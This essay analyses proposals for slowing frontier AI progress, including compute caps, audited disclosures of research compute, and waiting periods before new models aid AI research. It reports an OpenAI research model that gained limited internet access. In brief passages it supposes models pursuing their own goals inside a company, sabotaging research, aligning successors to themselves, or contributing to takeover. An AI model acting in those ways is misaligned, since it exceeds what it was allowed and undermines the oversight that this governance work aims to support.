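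The regulator would also have to choose a schedule without knowing *a*. If it assumed that *a* was 3 and let the ceiling rise by 29% a year, but *a* was actually 10, effective compute would grow at 65% of the present pace instead of the intended 50%.

One remedy is to adjust the threshold over time. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest doing so when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower its limit to compensate for better algorithms, and the European Commission can already revise the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. But under a method like Al Ramiah and colleagues', the regulator learns of an improvement only after someone has trained a model that uses it.

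### Whether efficiency depends on scale

The table has efficiency improving as fast under a cap as it does now, which may be too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with the older LSTM design at different scales. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. The study attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas came from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, which a cap would prevent.

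*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capability would eventually stall under a fixed cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a less extreme case, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of a model's time horizon. (The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success.) If that relationship holds, a slowly rising cap would work much better than the table implies.

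Relying on this would be risky. The experiments on transformers used at most 10^18 operations, so applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating across many orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself suggests that a lasting limit might lead researchers to develop algorithms suited to small runs, as some academic laboratories do today. Ho also notes that capability rose in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and thinks the more likely explanation is an improvement in data quality, which a cap on operations does not limit.

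### Ways around the count

Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scored tasks after pretraining, weakens the link between compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model. The 6 × P × D estimate also fits this stage badly, because a model may write many long attempts for each one it learns from, so a regulator would have to count chip time instead. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run and set a lower limit for further training of older models. The European Commission counts the main model's training but leaves out the training of separate models that score its attempts.

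A company can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses no training compute. The extra reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, but that cost falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If very long reasoning makes a model dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training. This would be easier if the reasoning needed so much compute that only large, already monitored data centres could supply it.

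A cap on training runs would also leave companies free to run AI systems that do research, because those systems use inference compute. AI progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which held the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed. The simulations leave out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so they don't show whether a training cap would stop the acceleration.

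Distillation transfers capability from a large model to a smaller one by training the small model to imitate the large one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and used 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for the model in the first example, its student would need about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's 10^25. The ratio may not hold, since DistilBERT was small by today's standards. Whatever the ratio, the Commission does not count the teacher's training towards the student's total. A ban on large runs would stop companies from training new teachers, but they could still use the ones they have. Under the draft treaty, the coalition's technical body could prevent distillation in monitored runs by leaving it off the list of approved methods.

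Finally, a company could split a training run into several stages, which the regulator would have to add together, or across many small clusters, which the regulator would also have to find. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 operations in about a week if the slow connections between them did not reduce efficiency, though in practice they do. The draft treaty treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and its limits on memory and connection speed also make this kind of training harder. But *The Closing Window* reports that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train across distant sites. Governments might respond by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might hide it.

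### Whether caps slow the search for better algorithms

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a tight enough cap might slow the algorithmic improvements that undermine it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute was needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

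The innovations often took little compute to develop. The paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time.

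Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under different caps.

| Cap on each researcher or company | Share of the 36 innovations that fits |
|---|---|
| Total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a 2019 model | About half |
| Hardware equal to 8 H100s | About half |

These caps are far stricter than any cap on single runs at the frontier, and they apply to all of a researcher's work combined. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the number needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 operations, and a cap near that level might then slow the search for new innovations.

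The study counts only the compute reported in successful papers. It misses failed experiments and much of the later testing at full size, so the research took more compute than the study's figures show. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and look for ideas that take little compute to test. The sample also excludes closed models and reinforcement learning, which are central to frontier work today.

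Innovations differ in importance, which a count of them does not reflect. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer shows how this can fit with Barnett's figures. Its inventors needed little compute, but its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. A cap would not have prevented its invention, though it would have withheld most of the benefit and might have kept researchers from seeing how good the idea was.

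### How governments could lose the lever

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks what could make a compute limit unenforceable by the time governments want one. One danger is hidden chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could track new chips fairly easily. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones. Most of the world's AI computing power still sits in a small number of large data centres, but even a tiny share of the total, if hidden, could eventually be enough for a dangerous training run.

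Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability every year, and nobody can make researchers forget them. Barnett classes this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse. By contrast, a government that refused inspections could later agree to them.

Limits on training compute would lose their effect most abruptly if someone trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no known method lets one government prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Governments would then have to watch the small clusters that run models as well as the large ones that train them. Companies are racing to build models that can substantially automate AI research, which Barnett counts as dangerous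 because they could help build more dangerous ones.

Barnett sees no clear signal that would warn governments before it is too late, so he recommends that they act early. They could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. None of these steps slows AI by itself. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt. A halt needs much stronger assurance than a modest slowdown. A government that wanted to delay its own companies by a year could tolerate some smuggled chips, as long as nobody could use them to overtake the frontier.

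### How a training cap does on the three tests

Outsiders can measure training compute better than most of the alternatives. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the 30% error that the European Commission allows equals about six weeks of algorithmic progress. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The main weakness is that a chip's location does not reveal its task. Until regulators can get secure reports from the chips themselves on whether they are training a model or running one, they need inspectors on site or have to rely on the company's records.

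The second premise, that the limit slows capability after companies adapt, is much weaker. A cap would probably slow the frontier at first, because part of companies' progress now comes from larger runs. But they could shift to improving algorithms and data and to longer reasoning, and the chips freed by the cap would help them. Lowering the cap on a schedule would offset better algorithms but not longer reasoning. According to *The Closing Window*, governments would probably also need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

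Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a compute limit guards against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. This is a strength, since a regulator doesn't have to guess which ability will cause harm. A cap mainly reduces step hazard by making jumps to stronger models smaller or less frequent. It does little about state hazard from existing models, and a company with spare chips could run more copies of them.

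## Limits on compute spent on capabilities research

A cap on training runs applies to one job at a time, but most of the compute that improves models goes into other jobs, such as trial runs, failed runs, data generation and filtering, and AI agents that write research code. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts the final training run at about 10% of a company's research compute, based mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. If that is roughly right, a rule that limits only final runs leaves about 90% of research compute unrestricted.

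The alternative is to limit capabilities research as a whole. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying only a company's training runs would build up a "software overhang" of better methods, which someone could steal before the company used them.

Limiting compute for capabilities research would cut into the largest part of some companies' budgets. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. A regulator would need a finer breakdown, because research and development includes safety work. But the filing shows that a company can produce at least a rough split in a document where false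 figures have legal consequences.

### Floors for customers and for safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed limiting capabilities research indirectly, by requiring companies to use their compute for other things. In Lifland and colleagues' example, each frontier company would spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving up to 5% for improving its models. Requiring companies to spend 100% on serving customers would amount to a pause, though engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and a company that anticipated the rule could generate training data in advance.

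The safety floor depends mainly on its publication requirement. Lifland and colleagues would have the company publish the results of everything it runs on its safety compute, and nearly all of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the chips and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so. Without the requirement, a regulator would have to decide whether each project was really safety research. That would be hard, because the company knows far more about its projects than the regulator does, and most of them probably mix safety with capabilities.

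However, a company won't run safety experiments on its best methods if it then has to publish them, and researchers may learn less about frontier models from experiments on older methods. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. They would exempt code that reveals a model's design from publication, and let researchers ask auditors for further exemptions. If this produced useful safety work without much capability progress, the government could raise the floor to 25%. They also take seriously a version in which the research stays private and auditors estimate how much it would improve the company's frontier models.

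### A cap with verified disclosures

In November the same group proposed a direct cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, and a way to check it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) call the four-step method "verified compute allocation disclosures".

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For a research job it also records the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's request it records the model, the amount of text, and whether the exchange feeds into training.
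2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI models and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. Chips that are switched off, broken or newly delivered count as idle.
3. **Publication.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of the projects that it classed as non-capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
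4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's law, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Chief executives and boards would then want to be sure the figures were right, which would probably lead to a lot of internal checking.

They illustrate the cap with two versions of a company's disclosure.

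| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer service that feeds training counts towards the cap, so the company's total falls from 66% to 20%.

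In an accompanying blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

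### How much a cap slows research

Gan models the speed of capability research as

v = φ × R^ε.

Here v is the speed at which capability rises, φ is how productive the company's current models are at research, and R is the compute spent on capabilities research. The exponent ε, the elasticity, measures how strongly speed responds to compute. Doubling the speed takes twice the compute if ε is 1, and four times the compute if ε is 1/2.

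Gan assumes that ε is 1/2 and that a company's total compute doubles every six months. Suppose a rule cuts capabilities research from 64% of compute to 15%. Research compute falls to 15/64, or 23%, of its former amount. Because ε is 1/2, research speed immediately falls to the square root of 0.23, or about 48% of its former level.

But 15% of a growing total is itself growing. Research compute returns to its old absolute amount once the total has grown by a factor of 64/15, which takes

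6 × log₂(64/15) ≈ 12.6 months.

The company is still slower than it would have been without the cap, since by then it would have had more than four times as much research compute.

The 12.6 months are also an upper limit on the delay. From then on, the capped company has the research compute it would have had 12.6 months earlier without the cap. It therefore follows the same path at most 12.6 months late, and slightly less in practice because it made some progress in the meantime. The limit doesn't depend on the elasticity, but it does depend on how fast compute grows. If total compute doubled only once a year, the limit would be about 25 months. The 12.6 months may be close to Larsen and Dean's estimate partly by coincidence, but the similarity does make a delay of about a year plausible.

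The elasticity matters more for the immediate slowdown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Researchers come up with ideas and write code, and they need compute to test the ideas, so neither labour nor compute is much use without the other. If labour stays the same, the cut from 64% to 15% leaves 52% of the original speed. But AI labour also runs on chips, so more compute means more AI researchers as well as more experiments, as Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* In the extreme case, where AI agents do all of the research and the cap cuts their numbers in the same proportion, speed falls to 23% of the original. A cap should therefore have a stronger effect as companies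 automate their research, which is when advocates of pacing most want one.

Anthropic's recent acceleration gives some evidence on whether research compute matters this much. METR's central estimate is that the company's progress has doubled in speed, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that *research* compute explains a lot of it. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and once he accounts for that, the share of the acceleration due to AI help falls from 80% to less than half. If he is right, a limit on final training runs would have left much of the acceleration unchecked, and a limit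 on research compute would have restrained it. But he infers what Anthropic would have done from its incentives, so published figures on how the company divided its compute would be a better test.

### A share or a fixed amount

A cap can also limit the absolute amount of research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a yearly cap on each company's total, which the regulator could raise or lower as evidence came in. Companies just below the cap would pay a tax that rose with their research compute, and a company could earn a higher cap by showing that it could manage faster progress safely. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance to train one model.

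The next table shows how many months it takes to reach a milestone under each kind of cap, assuming the same elasticity and compute growth as before.

| No cap | Research limited to 15% of compute | Research fixed at 15% of today's total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | 19 months | 36 months |
| 24 months | 34 months | 107 months |

The share cap adds about seven months to what would have been the first year of progress, but only about three to the second. Lifland and colleagues criticise their own floors because a constant share yields most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels. They would rather have the time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and the models are more useful for safety research. They would be confident about imposing strict limits once AI can fully automate software engineering. Waiting until then would put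 more of the delay at higher capability levels, but the government might change its mind, or might not recognise the milestone until companies had passed it.

A fixed amount, by contrast, becomes stricter every month relative to the company's growing stock of chips, and in this example it comes close to halting progress. It also builds up a much larger overhang. After two years the company has 16 times as much total compute. If the government then lifted the rule and the company went back to spending 64% of its compute on research, its research compute would jump 68-fold and its speed about eightfold. Lifting the share cap would only double its speed. A regulator who chose a fixed amount would probably have to raise it on a schedule and end it gradually.

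A share cap gives companies a reason to grow. Gan points to research on "intensity standards", which set limits as a ratio to output and can lead firms to expand. A company at the 15% limit can double its research compute by doubling its total compute, as long as it finds customers for most of the new chips. Revenue from those customers helps pay for more chips. Under a fixed cap, a company can't raise its limit by growing.

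A fixed cap affects only the largest companies, so more of their rivals could catch up, which would make some risks worse. It also encourages a company to split into several legal entities, each with its own allowance, unless the regulator counts related companies as one. A share cap doesn't encourage splitting, because 15% of each half adds up to 15% of the whole, provided the rule covers both halves.

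### Mixed research and customers' data

A method that makes a model notice and report its own mistakes would make it more honest, and probably also a better programmer. Dean and Larsen would count work on this method as capabilities research, because their definition includes any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Such a broad definition makes it hard to hide capabilities research in the safety budget, but it also makes useful safety projects like this one compete for the same 15% as projects that only make the model stronger. A company worried about its rivals may cut the safety projects first.

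The August floors would count the project as safety research as long as the company published it, but it would still affect capabilities. Lifland and colleagues assume that the 25% of compute spent on safety advances capabilities as much as an extra 5% spent on them directly. The company officially has 5% for capabilities, so this doubles its effective capabilities compute and, with an elasticity of 1/2, raises research speed by 41%. These side effects matter more when the limit on capabilities research is tighter. They also matter for when to commit to a safety share, since Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that committing early has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

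Serving customers can also contribute to research, because companies can train models on customers' conversations. Under the August proposal, companies would agree not to train on these conversations or buy AI-generated data from outside. The November proposal allows training on them but counts the compute that produced them towards the cap. Chip-hours may be a poor measure here, because a conversation in which an expert corrects a model's reasoning takes little compute but could be very valuable as training data. The cap also increases the supply of such conversations, since in Dean and Larsen's example the compute for customers rises from 21% to 52% of the total.

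Either approach requires auditors to trace where the training data came from. Some customers have contracts that forbid the company from keeping their conversations, so auditors could see how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for.

### Chips and labour outside the cap

Larger gaps arise when the research runs on chips other than the company's own. Another firm might run experiments or generate data for the company, or the company might use a competitor's model to do its research. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying projects, partly because people can drift into both without meaning to deceive anyone. They want companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

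According to Lifland, auditors have to check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using any others. The second check requires an inventory of everything the company owns or rents. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests including any computing power or paid AI service that the company controls, if the results benefit its research. That would cover a contractor working to order, but not independent researchers who publish a better algorithm for everyone. A cap on individual companies can't do much about progress that spreads in this way.

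The cap also doesn't limit research labour. On Greenblatt's formula, a company could make up for the cut from 64% to 15% with 3.3 times as much of it. No company could quickly hire that many capable researchers, though it could attract some from its rivals. It could more easily use AI agents, so Dean and Larsen count the compute that runs agents doing capabilities research towards the cap, which leaves less for experiments. But each agent could still get more done per chip-hour as models improve, and researchers could favour ideas that take little compute to test. By Barnett's count, about half of the past innovations he studied were of this kind.

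These substitutes make the cap weaker than the simple formula suggests, but probably not useless. A company that spends most of its compute on research presumably finds the experiments valuable, so losing three-quarters of them would likely slow its progress.

### What auditors could catch

Leicht's objection that input limits "seem fairly easy to game" applies to limits on capabilities research compute. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute, and they could roughly check its reported research compute by subtracting the compute used to serve customers. But this check fails if the company labels research as serving customers, so auditors need to know what the jobs are for.

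Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. The effect of this error depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports spending 15% could be spending 21%. In the earlier illustration, its research would be 18% faster than the regulator thought, and the longest possible delay would fall from 12.6 months to 9.6. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the company could be spending 15.9%, and the longest possible delay would fall by only about two weeks.

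The random sample of 30 projects helps to detect mislabelled compute. Suppose 10% of the compute that a company classes as non-capabilities research is really improving its models. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the mislabelled projects is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If the company mislabels only 2%, the chance is 45%, but a new sample arrives every two weeks. Recognising such a project from its description is harder. An outside expert might not be able to tell whether an experiment on how models represent their goals is also a step towards a better training method.

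Converting different chips into one unit can introduce errors. If a company's research chips are twice as fast as the official conversion assumes, and its other chips are converted correctly, a reported share of 15% is actually 26%.

Auditors would also need extensive access to confidential work. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to protect information that could speed up other developers. Totals for broad categories reveal less than the redacted evidence would have, so companies may be more willing to publish them. Descriptions of individual projects are likely to cause more disputes.

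Research compute seems measurable enough to enforce a large cut but not a precise limit. Even with substantial errors, an auditor should be able to tell a company that spends 15% of its compute on capabilities research from one that spends 64%, but telling 15% from 20% would be much harder. The auditing could still be worth setting up, because Lifland thinks nearly every pacing rule needs it. Without it, a company could evade almost any of them by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

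### Whether the danger falls

A cap on research compute directly limits recursive self-improvement, because the compute used by AI agents that help build the next model counts toward the cap. This makes the cap more relevant to safety than a limit on final training runs. The chips it frees can still be used for other things, and the cap's effect on danger depends a lot on what those are.

If the chips are used to serve customers, more copies of existing models will run. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute for customers grows two and a half times, on top of the growth in the company's total. That is good for customers and revenue, but it may increase the state hazard from models already in use, especially if they act as agents with broad permissions. Part of the increase in the example goes to programs that check for misuse, which should offset some of the added hazard.

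The case is stronger if much of the freed compute goes to safety research. In the same example, non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11% of compute while capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. If all the non-capabilities research is safety work, and its speed is also proportional to the square root of compute, safety research goes 1.66 times as fast and capabilities research 0.54 times as fast. The company then does about three times as much safety research for each step in capability. Unlike the initial slowdown, this ratio doesn't fade as the company buys more chips, because both kinds of research speed up together.

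A simple cap doesn't guarantee safety research any of the freed compute, since a company could comply by giving all of it to customers. The August design does guarantee safety research a share, but requires the company to publish it. A regulator could combine the November cap with a smaller minimum for safety research, which would leave the company some choice over the rest.

No version of the cap limits how capable a model may become. One good idea could produce a large jump in capability within the 15%, and the company's staff could use the new model for research the same day. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally add a rule against using the newest models for research, because a cap slows progress immediately, while more of the rule's benefits come later.

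## Release dates and waiting periods

Unlike a cap on research compute, a rule about dates can stop a company from putting its newest model to work on the next one the day training ends. Days are easy to count, and AI companies already hold models back by choice, but a rule that "delays the model" could delay any of four events.

| Event | What the company can do while it waits | How outsiders can learn the date |
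|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Run experiments, improve its algorithms, keep training older models | Records of what its chips are doing |
| Staff start using the model | Train and test the model, and work with older ones | Logs of every use of the model |
| The model starts helping to build its successor | Use the model for anything else, and perhaps sell it | Logs that also show the purpose of each use |
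| The public gets the model | Use it for everything inside the company | Anyone can see it |

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 April, starts using it for research that day, and plans to release it on 1 June. If a rule delays the release until 1 September, customers wait three more months, but the company's researchers will have had the model for five months by then. If a rule instead forbids research use until 1 July, customers still get the model on 1 June, a month before the researchers can use it in their work.

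### Public release

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model without the company's help, and the company can hardly fake the date. Companies also have some practice waiting a few weeks for tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and spent about three weeks evaluating it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

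But delaying a release does little to slow capability, because the company can keep using the model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar point about safety. Staff could misuse an unreleased model, the model could pursue its own goals inside the company, and thieves could steal it. *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to delaying release unless developers also delay development and internal deployment. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then withheld from the public for four months, though its own researchers could still use it.

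A long hold on release has some indirect effects. The company earns less, so it may buy fewer chips, though for now it has spare chips that would otherwise be serving customers. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so the hold may slow the followers more than the leader. The hold also widens the gap between the company's internal models and the ones that legislators and outside researchers can try, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fast AI is moving.

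### What companies delayed in 2026

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, postponed pretraining of the company's next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

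Lifland reports a much smaller effect on capability. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November could have used.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a company has really delayed a run. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham. That seems likely for such a public promise, but the prospect of a whistleblower is weak support for a rule. A regulator could set an earliest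 start date for a run, but it couldn't easily require a company to start six weeks later than planned, because the company chooses the planned date.

Anthropic delayed the three later events too. It pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and began waiting briefly before using new models for research. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its programs for detecting misuse improve, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on Amodei's essay.

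OpenAI's delays that autumn were responses to problems. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pause was shorter than Anthropic's delay, but it stopped work already under way.

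OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a stronger model. Cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop a company's researchers from using the model, and outsiders can't see whether OpenAI's researchers did.

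### Waiting before a model can build its successor

Amodei's November essay proposes a legal limit on the third event in the table. A company that develops a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

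A waiting period avoids the awkward question of how much help from AI is too much when limiting recursive self-improvement. Companies could keep using AI to write code and run experiments, as long as the AI wasn't new.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic's staff will not use it for capabilities research, though they may use it for safety and security. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic, arguing that if a company thinks its rivals would build AI less safely, falling behind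 them could raise the total risk.

In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research. Companies would have a reason to release a model before their own researchers could use it, so society would see new abilities earlier relative to the people building on them. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

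A more detailed design comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Under this design:

1. The company computes a hash of a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and files it with an auditor. If anyone changes even one weight, the hash no longer matches. The auditor learns nothing useful about the model from the hash.
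2. For a fixed number of calendar days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90.
3. Training continues in the meantime, and the company files later checkpoints as they appear.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model that is already causing damage. A standards body then confirms or revokes the decision.

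This wait is broader than Amodei's, since it blocks nearly all internal use and not only research on capabilities.

### How much delay the waits would cause

Lifland estimated the effect of waiting periods on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates their effect on superintelligence.

| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
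|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

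A 60-day wait can cause more than 60 days of delay because the delays accumulate. When a model starts helping with research later, its successor arrives later and then has to wait too. Häggström used this reasoning to estimate the maximum delay from Anthropic's trial. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the trial adds 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half of that, because research continues during each wait with the best model that has already completed its own, which is only slightly worse.

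### Why a short wait costs little speed

Suppose that improvements in AI double the speed of research every six months. A company that has to use AI from L months ago then works at a fraction

2^(−L/6)

of its normal speed. Counting a month as 30 days, a 60-day wait gives 2^(−1/3) = 0.79, a loss of 21%. The loss depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Wait | Speed lost if AI doubles research speed every year | Every six months | Every three months |
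|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 60 days | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| 90 days | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 9 months | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The table shows the reasoning behind Lifland and colleagues' claim that the nine-month rule has the largest effect when AI is advancing fastest and is therefore most dangerous. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will take off could accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow AI only slightly.

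These figures are the loss on the day a company has to switch to older models. The lasting loss is smaller, because once progress slows, an old model is less far behind a new one. If the company settles at a fraction r of its normal speed, then during the wait the frontier advances by only r × L months' worth of normal progress, so

r = 2^(−rL/6).

For a 60-day wait, r is about 0.83, and for a nine-month wait it is about 0.56, so the lasting losses are 17% and 44%, instead of 21% and 65%. At those speeds, a milestone that was a year away arrives about two and a half months late with a 60-day wait, and about nine and a half months late with a nine-month wait. The delay for the 60-day wait is close to Lifland's two months, though his model is far more detailed.

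Anthropic's record suggests that six months may be too short a doubling time for now. If AI help accounts for 80% of the doubling in speed that METR estimated, losing that extra help would slow the company by about 40%. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is less than half, the slowdown would be under 25%. A nine-month wait today would probably reduce speed by less than the 65% in the table.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation of METR's results, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. If so, a short wait would slow progress by a larger fraction, but the delay would have less time to accumulate. In the six-month example, a 60-day wait delays a milestone that is half a year away by only about five weeks.

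### When the clock starts

A waiting period needs a starting point, and AI training doesn't always have a clear one. If the period starts at the first checkpoint, a company could file a weak version on 1 March, train it for two more months, and start using a much stronger model on 1 May. If the period starts when training ends, the company could keep training indefinitely and let its staff use the model in the meantime, saying that it isn't finished.

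Giving each checkpoint its own waiting period solves most of this, because nobody has to decide when one model ends and another begins. If a company files a new checkpoint every week and the wait is 60 days, its staff always work with a version that is between 60 and 67 days old. But a model that learns continuously from its work would have to stay frozen for staff use, which might make it considerably less useful.

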